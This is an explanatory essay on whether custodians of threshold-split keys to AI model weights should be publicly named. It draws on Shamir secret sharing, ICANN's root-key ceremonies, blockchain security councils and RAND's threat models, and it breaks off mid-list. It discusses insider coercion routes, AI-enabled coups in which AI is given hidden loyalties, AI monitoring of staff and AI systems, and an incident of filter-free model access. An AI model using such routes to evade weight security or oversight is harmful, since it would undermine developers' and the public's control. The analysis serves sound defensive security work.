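# Should the People Who Hold Keys to AI Model Weights Be Publicly Named?

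## What custodians of model weight keys do, and what can be disclosed about them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. A developer can protect them by encrypting the file and dividing the key among several custodians, who are people or organisations that each hold a part that is useless alone. The file can then be opened only when enough custodians agree. Publishing the custodians' names would let outsiders check that they are independent of the developer and notice when a new one joins, while keeping the names secret would make the custodians harder to threaten, bribe or deceive. The developer could also disclose the names only to certain parties, such as an auditor or a government.

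### Why anyone would want the weights

Ordinary users reach a model only through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights avoids these controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this as its reason for guarding weights in particular in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A thief could run the model on outside hardware without monitoring and question it indefinitely, which is roughly what someone seeking extended help with a weapon would need. The thief could probably also remove the model's refusals with a little further training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' published rules by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also warns that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps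 the weights secure.

Many people inside the company can already use the model, so they have a different motive. A private copy would let them use it without being logged.

### Dividing the key

Once model weights are encrypted, their security depends on guarding a short key rather than a very large file. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes a file format for encrypted weights, assumes that an attacker can copy the complete file and analyze it with any tool. The attacker still gets nothing usable without the keys, but the paper treats protecting the keys as out of scope, which is a large omission. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that stealing such a large file would take a long time. A 256-bit key fits on an index card, so limiting the rate of outgoing data would not slow its theft.

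A threshold scheme deals with this by splitting the key into *n* shares of which any *k* suffice, written *k*-of-*n*. The usual construction, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, rests on school algebra. Suppose the key is 20 and the developer wants a 3-of-5 scheme. It picks two random numbers, say 6 and 4, and writes down the parabola

f(x) = 20 + 6x + 4x²

The five shares are the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 30, 48, 74, 108 and 150. The key is the height at x = 0, and nobody receives that. Three points fix a parabola, so any three custodians can work back to it. The first, third and fifth, for example, compute (15 × 30 − 10 × 74 + 3 × 150) ÷ 8 = 20. Two custodians are stuck, because endlessly many parabolas pass through two points and each gives a different key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, which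 removes the hints that ordinary whole numbers would leak.)

When three custodians type their shares into one computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key. Custodians in other fields therefore use a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded session in which they create or use a key. In other schemes, each custodian performs part of the decryption separately, so the whole key never exists in one place.

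A quorum is any group of custodians large enough to unlock the weights. A 3-of-5 scheme has sixteen quorums: ten groups of three, five groups of four and one group of all five. A blocking group is the smallest group whose refusal or loss prevents unlocking. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, its size is *n* − *k* + 1. For 3-of-5 this is three, because only two custodians remain if three refuse.

| Scheme | Custodians needed to unlock | Custodians needed to block |
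|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

The two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so a developer that raises the threshold to make theft harder also makes the system more vulnerable, by the same amount, to sabotage and accidents.

Who holds the shares matters as much as the threshold. If it takes three of five shares to rebuild the key, and the developer gives two to its own staff and three to outsiders, the staff need one outsider to agree before they can unlock anything. The three outsiders could rebuild the key without the company, but they couldn't use it without the encrypted file, which the company still has.

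### What a quorum controls

The main weakness of the arrangement is that a computer cannot run an encrypted model in the ordinary way. To answer a request, the servers must hold the decrypted weights in memory. A model that serves customers around the clock therefore stays decrypted, and asking three custodians to approve each request would be impractical. Custodians can control rare events, such as opening a stored backup, moving the weights to a new data centre, giving a copy to a partner or a government, or releasing the model, but they cannot control every use. They also cannot take back a copy that somebody made while the weights were decrypted.

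Hardware may narrow this gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. It ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Confidential computing uses processors that keep the weights sealed off from the rest of the machine while the model runs. With such equipment, custodians could approve one program on one set of machines and withhold the key from everything else. In July 2026, however, the paper still listed both technologies as things for the field to build.

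Another line of research avoids relying on a single key. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), many participants train or serve a model together, and each holds only a slice of it. An attacker could try to collect the slices over time by rejoining under new identities. The design counters this by changing the slices so that those from different times do not fit together, while the model as a whole behaves exactly as before. This makes stolen slices useless without anyone having to check who the participants are. Custodians of a key lack this protection, and their scheme fails if one person holds three of the five seats under three names.

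An April 2026 incident shows that models can be misused without anyone taking their weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was reachable for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody had taken any weights, so even perfect custodians of the weight keys would not have noticed the misuse.

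### Who approves access today

Many people at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, need the weights. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), many teams collect data and train and refine a model, so many people end up with access. The paper's first remedy is "least privilege", under which staff get access only for as long as they need it and a dedicated team monitors who has access.

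Anthropic has published the most detail on approvals. Since May 2025, an employee who wants access to weights has had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This resembles a threshold of two but differs in two important ways. Anthropic describes the second approval as peer review, so the approver is presumably a colleague. The rule is also enforced by an authorisation system, which an administrator could in principle reconfigure, whereas no administrator can use a 3-of-5 key with only two shares.

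Anthropic left "sophisticated insiders" out of the standard's scope, and defined them as insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Read literally, that definition covers everyone who can use the two-person procedure.

Other developers' published rules are less detailed. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 address the security of weights. Meta restricts access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts, and Microsoft encrypts weights and limits who can access the weights of its most capable models. Amazon is the most specific about keys. It keeps them in its own key management service, and staff must belong to the right permission group and have a hardware token. None of the weight-security passages that METR quotes mentions a custodian outside the company or names a keyholder.

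Anthropic's written recommendations have since gone further. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" for the stage at which AI could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for that stage relies on surveillance, with AI systems searching central logs of all critical development work for worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and said it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The public version of its roadmap does not mention outside keyholders.

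So none of these documents describes outside custodians, named or unnamed. This doesn't prove that none exist, because METR's comparison predates later revisions and a company might keep such an arrangement to itself. Claims about custodians of AI weights therefore rest on precedent, chiefly from the root key that secures the internet's naming system, from cryptocurrency and bank custody, and from courts.

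### Whom the custodians guard against

Outside thieves and foreign states are the obvious adversaries. If a threshold scheme protects a locked copy of the weights, they must reach *k* people, where one might otherwise be enough. These attackers go after people as well as software. Anthropic's list of attack routes includes coercing employees to assist, and custodians can be coerced too.

The fullest argument for worrying about the company's own leaders and staff is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can replace those people, a very small group, or one person, could seize a state, including an established democracy. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could staff an army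 or a ministry with AI that obeys only them. They could build hidden loyalties into AI that others go on to deploy. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

Custodians bear on the question of exclusive access. A chief executive could demand such access on grounds of security or productivity, and the demand would sound reasonable at the time. Forethought's advice to developers includes security "robust against senior executives" and sharing capabilities with several independent parties. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many such protections, and it puts more faith in those that no leader can remove alone. Outside custodians might be one such protection, provided the leader does not choose their successors.

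There are two reasons for caution about this argument. First, custody of keys would address only part of what Forethought fears. Custodians could stop an executive from decrypting a locked copy of the model and secretly running it elsewhere, but an executive who commands the company's servers can use the model already decrypted there. Second, the argument assumes AI far beyond that of April 2025, better than top human experts at the relevant skills. A reader could fairly have called that remote when the argument was published, but this is harder now that Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, although speeding up research is still far from taking over a country.

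A quorum of custodians could also sell the key, and a group large enough to block a quorum could withhold its shares for ransom or lose them. A subtler danger is capture, in which the developer's leaders or staff control enough custodians to unlock the weights, either openly or through stand-ins. In the 3-of-5 scheme with two seats in-house, they would need only one friendly "outsider". This risk makes it worth debating whether to name custodians, because the anonymity that protects an honest custodian from extortion also shields a stand-in from scrutiny.

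### What to disclose, and to whom

At least seven things could be disclosed about a body of custodians: how many there are, the threshold, the organisations they belong to, their countries, their names, their addresses, and which of them approved a given unlocking. Each could be disclosed to at least five audiences: the company, the fellow custodians, an auditor, a government and the public. That makes at least 35 separate choices, rather than one decision between public and secret. The table gives one invented policy as an example.

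| | Company | Fellow custodians | Auditor | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Organisation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Country | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Name | yes | no | yes | on request | no |
| Address | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Individual approvals | yes | no | yes | on request | totals only |

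From the threshold, outsiders can learn how many custodians a company would have to capture, and attackers can learn how many to target. Disclosing the custodians' countries shows whether a single government could order a whole quorum to open the weights. Disclosing their addresses would help a kidnapper without helping anyone judge their independence. For approvals, reporting that "three of five agreed on 4 March" is enough to show that a quorum acted. Naming the three would expose them, and the two who refused, to pressure.

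The effects of disclosing custodians' names also depend on who learns them. Even telling the company can be risky, because its leaders are among the people custodians guard against. Custodians who know one another can spot an impostor, but they can also collude. An auditor can keep a dated register of who holds each share and who replaced whom, and report on it without publishing it, but then the public has to trust the auditor.

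The cells are not fully independent, because anything disclosed to the public is disclosed to everyone. Items that look harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. For example, if an organisation has only one head of security, disclosing the organisation's name and country effectively names that person.

Developers already give different audiences different amounts of detail on other matters. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some details removed, including details of organisations it works with. It also redacts its safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and gives the full text to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. The trust is an oversight body that, since April 2026, has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers for the risk reports. These readers are a sensible choice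 for a roadmap but would be an odd one for a list of custodians, because "all full-time employees" includes every insider the custodians are there to restrain.

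## The case for publishing custodians' names

A developer that keeps its custodians secret asks the public to take its word that they are independent. That word is worth little when the developer's own leaders are among the people the custodians are there to restrain. If the developer publishes the names, other people can check. The argument has five parts:

1. Outsiders can look for ties to the company. With a name, a reporter or a former employee can search shareholdings, past jobs, research grants and family connections. An auditor can search too, but the developer usually pays the auditor, and a custodian's old colleagues may know things that no auditor would find.
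2. A stand-in is harder to pass off. An executive who wants a friendly custodian needs somebody whose history survives that search and who is willing to undergo it. A cousin or a former assistant won't do.
3. A replacement shows. Executives who could not install three friends at once might install one a year. On a dated public list each change appears, and people can ask why the old custodian left.
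4. A named custodian can raise an alarm and be believed. Anybody can write to a newspaper claiming to hold a share of a key. If the name is already on the list, the reporter can go straight to whether the story is true.
5. A named custodian has a reputation to lose, whether by approving something indefensible or by being unreachable when it mattered.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Publishing names exposes custodians' ties and replacements only if someone bothers to check. A custodian could also raise an alarm without being publicly named. If the developer published a verification key for each seat, an unnamed custodian could sign a warning that anyone could confirm came from that seat. But readers would struggle to weigh the warning, because they would not know whether the signer was a respected engineer or a stand-in told to cause trouble.

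The evidence comes from two fields in which keyholders have been publicly identified for years: the internet's naming system and blockchain networks.

### Who guards the internet's root key

The Domain Name System turns a name such as example.org into the numeric address of a machine, so someone who can forge its answers can send people to the wrong machine. Since July 2010, its top level, the root, has carried digital signatures that let software detect forgeries. The chain of signatures starts from one private key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the naming system, is responsible for this key, and its affiliate PTI operates it. Most of the related documents appear under the older name IANA.

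Verisign, the company that maintains the root's list of top-level domains such as .com, signs that list daily with its own working key. The root key is used to sign Verisign's working keys, normally four times a year. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), each signing session covers the next quarter in nine overlapping slots, with signatures that last 21 days each. The keyholders therefore approve the quarterly signing, while Verisign signs the list each day without them. Custodians of model weights could similarly approve a transfer of the weights, but they could not approve every customer's request.

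Twenty-one volunteers, whom ICANN calls trusted community representatives, take part. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven each for the sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. They help activate the machine that holds the key. The other seven are recovery key share holders, who are needed only if the machines fail and staff have to restore the key from an encrypted backup.

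| | Cryptographic officers (each site) | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 7 |
| Needed to unlock | 3 | 5 |
| Needed to block | 5 | 3 |
| What each one keeps | A metal key to a deposit box in the operator's safe | A smart card carrying one share |
| Normal duty | One or two ceremonies a year | Yearly proof of possession |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same thresholds as PTI's statement. (On the newer machines, PTI also lets five of the seven officers rebuild the recovery key.)

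A key ceremony takes three or four hours and follows a published script. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe security controllers then give access to the signing machine and the deposit boxes. At least three officers unlock their own boxes and take out credentials in tamper-evident bags. They insert these one at a time into the signing machine, a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network. Staff check the fingerprint of Verisign's request with Verisign through a separate channel, such as the telephone, and then load the request by hand.

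Many people watch the ceremonies in which ICANN's root zone keys are used. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) lists Verisign's representatives, an independent audit firm and often other outside witnesses, along with three audit cameras and a webcast. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, the notice for a November 2025 session in Culpeper, describes the ceremony as a public event and offers a few places in the room. A public accounting firm independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign also audits the operation at least once a year.

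Counting the administrator, the witness, the two controllers and three officers, opening the machine takes seven people. PTI chose these combinations so that, if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude is below one in a million. It's worth seeing how much of that comes from the officers. If each of a site's seven officers is dishonest with probability 0.05, the chance that at least three are is

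35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ + 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + … ≈ 0.0038

or about 1 in 266. The rest, a factor of nearly four thousand, has to come from the other four people, and they work for the operator. If ICANN's management wanted to misuse the key and ordered those four to help, only the 1 in 266 would remain. Even that figure assumes that the officers' honesty is independent, which would be false if three of them owed ICANN a favour. The formula cannot detect such a favour, but somebody who knows the officers' names might.

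### Reading the list

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the public register of custodians, lists each person's name, country, role, numbered seat and years of service. It covers the 21 current keyholders, 12 backups and 23 retired representatives. The retired representatives include Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who was an officer from 2010 to 2013. A chart shows who has held each seat since 2010.

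An outsider can learn from this that the seven officers at each site come from seven different countries, so no government could order three of its own people to a ceremony. Two of the seven recovery holders are listed under the United States, well short of the five needed. The reserve is more heavily American, with five of its 12 members.

The register omits employers, though, so someone checking for ties to ICANN has to look them up elsewhere. The country column is also ambiguous. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* commits IANA to publishing the country of residence, while its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* commits it to publishing the country of citizenship. The difference matters for judging which government could pressure a custodian.

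The ceremony of 12 February 2025 is a good test of whether the public can see when a custodian is replaced. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* lists the objectives as signing Verisign's keys for the second quarter and replacing officers 3 and 4 at El Segundo. In the register, Amante Morales Alvaran of the Philippines replaces João Luis Silva Damas of Portugal in seat 3 in 2025, and Siren Hofvander of Sweden replaces Carlos Martinez of Uruguay in seat 4. Both departing officers had served fifteen years. IANA has posted the annotated script, the machine logs and the footage from three cameras, so anyone can check the session against its script.

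The records do not give the reasons for the two departures. IANA may retire officers who have served more than five years, but it says it will retire at most one per ceremony for that reason. Two departures on the same day suggest that at least one officer resigned. An outsider can infer this from public documents and, because both officers are named, can ask them why they left.

Outsiders can also audit the whole history without ICANN's cooperation. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records 18 replacements between 2010 and July 2025, while the register lists 19 retired seat-holders. The extra one is Robert Seastrom, an officer at Culpeper, whose successor, Lodrina Cherne, started in 2025. The May 2022 entry mentions that two representatives changed but doesn't name them. Eliminating the year's other replacements leaves Ondřej Filip and David Lawrence as the new ones. Lawrence took a recovery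 seat that Dan Kaminsky had left in 2021, so it was empty for at least four months.

NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) reported that Cherne was one of eight new representatives ICANN announced on 18 November 2025. The others were Tim April, Nabil Benamar, Kenny Huang, Ryan Hurst, Matt Pounsett, Nathalie Trenaman and Alison Wood. The register lists these seven as backups, so only Cherne became a keyholder.

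Publishing the names of backup custodians gives outsiders time to investigate them before they have any power. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010), the first published list, named 13 backups alongside the original 21. Ten of the 13 later held a seat, the last of them in 2024, so anyone suspicious of a successor could have started investigating years earlier. An AI developer that wanted to fill a vacancy with a friend would have to plan far ahead, or pass over the published reserve and explain why.

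### Why ICANN wanted people the public knew

ICANN's recruiting notice, ICANN (2010), presented the scheme as a way to "improve confidence and acceptance" in the new signatures by inviting recognised members of the technical community to take part, not as a defence against ICANN's own staff. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* gives the same reason today and adds a duty to report back to the community on how the operator manages the key.

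A developer could exploit this claim about public trust by appointing a panel of eminent people who reassure the public without checking anything. The root's officers, however, have work to do in the room. In *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses, a serving Culpeper officer describes checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags, confirming that staff follow the procedure, and holding a physical key. Reviews after each ceremony have led to changes as small as adding a plastic shield to hide a memory card's contacts.

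The same officer also publicly criticises the arrangement. Both sites are in the United States, so a single government could keep foreign officers out, and the officer asks whether ICANN should build facilities near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. The complaint is mild, but an anonymous custodian could hardly have published it as a first-hand account with travel dates.

A register of weight custodians should probably list who funds them as well as their names. ICANN's volunteers at first covered their own costs, which ICANN defended as a way of keeping them independent. In its 2014 review, ICANN asked whether reimbursing them would compromise that independence. IANA now offers them airfare, accommodation and a stipend for incidental costs. That seems reasonable, since otherwise only people with money or a generous employer could serve.

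Long service is also worth watching. In *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management*, Lamb (2010) told a technical meeting that terms would be annual if the first ceremony went well. Four of the original 21 custodians still hold their seats. Someone who has held the role for sixteen years has a reputation tied to it, but has also had time to become friendly with the operator.

ICANN reported in January 2014, after 14 ceremonies, that it had not removed any representative for lack of integrity or trustworthiness. This is weak evidence for naming, because the result would probably be the same if nobody had ever tried to corrupt them.

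### What L2BEAT asks of security councils

Blockchain networks have a more direct version of the problem. Many are rollups, which process transactions themselves and post the results to the larger Ethereum blockchain. Some rollups have a security council, a group of signers who can change the network's code and may therefore be able to take users' money. L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors rollups, grades them in stages by how much users must trust the people in charge.

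Under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a network with a council can reach Stage 1 only if the council has at least eight members and a 75 percent approval threshold. In a council of eight, six members must approve a decision, so three can block it. The members should be diverse, possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and the network should disclose their identities or pseudonyms "for the sake of transparency and accountability".

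L2BEAT also counts all the addresses that belong to one entity as a single participant. Suppose one company controls three of the eight signers in a 6-of-8 council. The council then has six entities, and the company plus any three others can approve a change. It counts as 4-of-6, or 67 percent, and fails on both size and threshold. The weight scheme in which one person holds several seats under different names would fail the same way, but only if somebody can tell who is behind each seat. A pseudonym does not reveal that, so allowing pseudonyms makes the counting rule harder to apply.

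L2BEAT's governance team goes further when it votes in elections for the council of Arbitrum, one of the larger rollups. In *Security Council Elections*, krst and Manugotsuka explain that they want members' identities known so that those who misbehave or fail to act on time "risk slashing their public reputation". They make an exception only for well-known pseudonymous people with exceptional reputations. This makes sense if the goal is to put reputations at risk, because a ten-year-old pseudonym can matter more to its owner than an obscure legal name, but it does little to help anyone looking for hidden ties.

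They also avoid candidates connected to Offchain Labs or the Arbitrum Foundation, which founded the network, because they see the council as a third-party guardian of users. One of the six candidates they backed is a co-founder of L2BEAT. They disclose this, so readers can discount the endorsement. Several of the six also sit on other networks' councils, so a handful of people hold power over several networks. Because the names are public, both users and attackers can see this.

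Reputation deters only people who expect to be found out. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* includes the caveat that even thorough identity checks cannot rule out members acting as proxies for someone else. Publishing a custodian's name lets more people look for such ties than a private check would. They may find an old business partnership or a shared address, but they are unlikely to find a promise made in private conversation.

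### If the vault does the protecting

A strong objection is that the vault keeps the root key safe, whether or not the officers are named. An officer's metal key opens one box, in a safe, in a guarded room. IANA publishes the PIN for the officers' smart cards, which is 11223344 for all of them. Someone who kidnapped three officers would get three metal keys and a PIN that is already public, and would still have to get past staff, two-factor doors and cameras in Virginia or California.

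Several of the root's protections work equally well whether or not an attacker knows who the custodians are:

- The officers' credentials stay in the operator's building, so there is nothing at an officer's home that works by itself.
- Nobody may hold two trusted roles, so an attacker who corrupts the officers still needs the controllers, the administrator and the witness.
- The signing machine is offline, which rules out tricking a custodian into approving something from a laptop.
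- Officers check numbered seals at each ceremony, which makes secret use between ceremonies risky.
- Recovery holders prove every year that they still have their cards, typically with a photograph that includes a secret phrase supplied by IANA.
- Background checks cover finances where the law allows, and IANA repeats them every five years.

ICANN publishes its custodians' names but keeps some things secret, including audit trails and details of the security measures around its hardware and software. A developer could take most of this approach with a locked copy of its weights, and its custodians' names would then be less useful to an outside thief.

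But ICANN owns the vault, which protects the key from thieves, and the named officers help protect the key from ICANN. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes if officers cannot attend before the current signatures expire. The credentials are in the building and the PIN is public, so the operator is physically able to sign without any officers. The officers deter a dishonest operator because they would find the damage and tell people who know them. They are witnesses at least as much as keyholders, and an anonymous witness is not much use.

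A developer that wants custodians to restrain its own leaders cannot copy this design unchanged. A chief executive who controls the building where the shares are stored would also control the shares, since he or she could have the storage drilled open. The custodians would have to keep their shares elsewhere, such as at home or in a bank, which would give thieves a reason to target those places.

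The recovery holders are the closer precedent, because they take their cards with them. IANA publicly recommends a deposit box at the holder's local bank, so an attacker knows both the names and where the cards probably are. According to the register, the current seven holders are in New Zealand, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago, the Czech Republic and the United States. A thief who collected five cards could decrypt a backup, but the backups are in the operator's safes. Weight custodians would have the same protection against outsiders, since their shares are useless without the encrypted file. However, a theft of weights would be harder to remedy, because nobody can recall a stolen model, whereas PTI plans to be able to publish a replacement root key within 48 hours.

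Company insiders may already have the encrypted file, so the custodians' key shares are the only thing in their way. Keeping the names secret would not do much to stop insiders, because the leaders who appointed the custodians and the staff who arrange their travel know who they are. Unless someone outside the company appoints the custodians and keeps the list, secrecy hides the names from outsiders, including anyone who might have noticed that a custodian was a stand-in.

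## The case for keeping custodians' names secret

An attacker has to identify a custodian before threatening, bribing or deceiving them, or getting a court order against them. A developer that publishes custodians' names does this for the attacker, who can then quickly find a custodian's employer, home town, conference schedule and family. If the developer keeps the names secret, the attacker has to search for them, which costs money and may alert someone.

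A major argument for secrecy is that it protects custodians' families. Custodians can choose to accept the danger, but their children have not, and kidnappers have already taken relatives of cryptocurrency holders to force a payment. Secrecy can also keep custodians from knowing who the others are, which would make it hard for them to agree to sell a key. Some good candidates might also refuse the job if their names would be public.

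### How attackers reach people with access

*Securing AI Model Weights* is the standard early account of how thieves might take a model. For it, RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes to the weights. Five of the routes run through people and institutions:

- Bribery and persuasion. The attacker pays for a favour, or finds someone with a grievance or a cause. The target may not see the payment as a bribe if it arrives as a fee for trying out new software.
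- Extortion. The attacker threatens the target, or the target's friends and family, with violence, prison or ruin. Some attackers create their own leverage by talking someone into copying one harmless-looking file and then threatening to report it.
- Planted candidates. An intelligence service trains people and helps them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before it picks a target.
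- Leverage over an organisation. An investor or donor gives money that looks innocent and later uses it to demand access.
- Access that the leaders approve. Somebody pays the organisation, often covertly, and its executives cooperate.

Keeping custodians' names secret would mainly hinder bribery and extortion, which RAND says often begin with a search for someone who has access and is vulnerable or influential. Secrecy would do nothing to stop executives from selling access, since they already know the names. It could help a little against planted candidates. IANA's published reserve list gives reporters years to investigate future custodians, but it also gives an intelligence service years to befriend them.

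Attackers can also lie about who they are, and RAND's researchers describe how they can choose a false identity and cause to suit the target. Someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might hear from a supposed transparency campaigner, while someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might hear about a plan to slow it down. Weight custodians would be unusually exposed to this because a developer looking for credible outsiders will probably choose people who have written about AI, and an attacker could learn from their writing which story to use on each of them.

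Extortion takes little skill. RAND's example is a minor criminal who finds out where a person lives and threatens to stab them. Planting a candidate costs far more, so it is mostly a method for capable states. In a follow-up study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, used the same five classes of attacker as the 2024 report:

| Attackers | People | Time | Budget up to |
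|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professionals | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicates (insiders also belong here) | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| Leading state-backed groups on ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The 20 experts RAND consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible for all five classes, and the workshop participants called them the highest-priority threat. Experts in the 2024 study had disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks were, so the later rating may partly reflect whom RAND asked. It also concerns the theft of research ideas rather than weights. But a custodian's share is more like an idea than a set of weights, because a person can pass it on in conversation, whereas a frontier model's weights are too large to memorize.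 A frightened custodian could read out a share over the telephone.

RAND's remedies don't include hiding names. For staff with access, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list background screening, monitoring for odd behaviour, reports of relationships that could expose someone to coercion, reviews of what staff publish, and limits on travel. At the highest level of security, staff might have to live on site. They also list splitting the most sensitive keys among several parties, but don't say whether outsiders should know who those parties are. RAND therefore supports the premise that attackers go after people, but the conclusion that custodians should be anonymous needs another source.

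The best reply is that outside custodians can't let the developer read their messages and approve their holidays. They have other jobs, and such controls would end their independence. Without those protections, they have to rely more on anonymity.

There is little evidence that publicity would put candidates off. In its 2024 study, RAND thanks 18 experts by name, "as well as those who did not opt to be named", and the unnamed experts had only given advice. On the other hand, IANA's public reserve list has 12 people on it. But officers run little personal risk because their credentials stay in the vault, and it would presumably be harder to recruit someone to keep a key share at home.

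### Governments and borders

*Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) treats a government as the strongest attacker on a divided secret, which can take whatever legal action its political system allows and can also recruit informants. In one of the paper's invented cases, three journalists hold shares in a 2-of-3 scheme, and one loses hers when somebody takes her USB stick at a border. The stick reveals nothing by itself, and she can still recover the secret using her two colleagues' shares.

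Border officials can take a key share from anyone they happen to search, but they would search a known custodian on purpose. Secrecy therefore helps against a foreign government that cannot order the developer to hand over the list. It does much less against the developer's own government, which can demand the names from the company and then approach the custodians directly.

### The signers' rule

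Many organisations that hold cryptocurrency use a shared account, or multisig, which pays out only when several signers approve. The Ethereum Foundation's *Multisig SOP*, which sets out procedures for these accounts, states that a signer "must never reveal they are a signer", to reduce the risk of virtual or physical attack.

This document may be one person's working notes rather than Ethereum Foundation policy. It sits on a notes site under the ethereum.org domain, has no date, and identifies its author only by the handle "fredrik". The Red Guild's *secure multisig best practices*, another guide for signers, almost certainly drew on it, since its acknowledgements list "the EF's multisig SOP notes" as a source of ideas.

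The other rules show that the secrecy hides signers from strangers but not from their colleagues. Signers must use a separate address for each account and never use it for anything else. The stated reason is to avoid mistakes and break-ins, but the rule also means that nothing on the public ledger links the address to the signer's other finances. Before adding an approval, each signer must check that the intended keyholder made the first signature willingly, because an unusual request may come from someone under duress. To check this, signers need to know one another or have a reliable way to reach one another.

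A coordinator also knows who the signers are. When signers change keys, they sign a message with the new address and confirm the change on a video call with the coordinator or a deputy. The same procedures warn signers about deepfaked audio and video, so the call alone would be a weak check.

Other industry guidance also has organisations privately link addresses to people. *Secure multisig best practices*, from the cryptocurrency security group Security Alliance, tells organisations to document each account's purpose, rules and signer addresses. Signers state their affiliation in a signed message, and naming an organisation is enough. The group's separate checklist, *SFC*, requires organisations to say whether they verify that each address belongs to the intended person, and whether they have a process for verifying signers periodically. An outsider watching an Ethereum account can see one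 signer's address replace another, but cannot tell whether a different person controls the new one.

Secrecy is one of several defences against coercion. A 2026 Security Alliance conference talk, *Why Your Multisig Won't Save You*, lists coerced signers among the threats that remain even when a transaction needs several approvals, and proposes making transactions reversible. The Red Guild suggests an optional duress code that a signer under threat can use to warn the others. A duress code would work for custodians of weights, but reversibility would not.

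These rules seem to contradict L2BEAT, which wants the members of a network's security council to disclose their identities or at least their pseudonyms. The rules probably differ because the signers do different jobs. People who guard an organisation's own money answer to that organisation, which knows who they are, whereas members of a security council have power over the money of strangers, who want to know who holds that power. Custodians who restrain an AI developer on the public's behalf are closer to a council than to a treasury, so the rules for treasury signers are a weaker precedent than they first appear.

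Cryptography can hide even the existence of a group of signers. Blockchain Commons (2025) explained at a December meeting that with Bitcoin's older shared accounts, everyone can see that several people signed. But newer threshold signatures look like any other signature. Weight custodians would not need threshold signatures for this purpose, because opening an encrypted file puts nothing on a public ledger. Outsiders would learn of an approval only if the developer or a custodian told them.

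### Tails publishes its method and hides the list

Tails is an operating system that people run from a USB stick to avoid surveillance. The project signs each release with a key so that users can tell a genuine copy from a fake. If someone stole that key, the project would publish a revocation certificate to warn everyone to stop trusting it. In case they were all in prison or dead, the developers designed a way to divide the certificate among trusted people. They published the full design, and their invitation to new holders says that "the only secret component is the list of people" who have shares.

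The design has four groups. Group A is the project's board, and each board member has a different share. Groups B, C and D are outsiders, and everyone in a group has an identical copy of that group's share. Any three different shares rebuild the certificate, so there are four ways to do it:

- three board members
- two board members and one outsider
- one board member and two outsiders from different groups
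- three outsiders, one each from B, C and D

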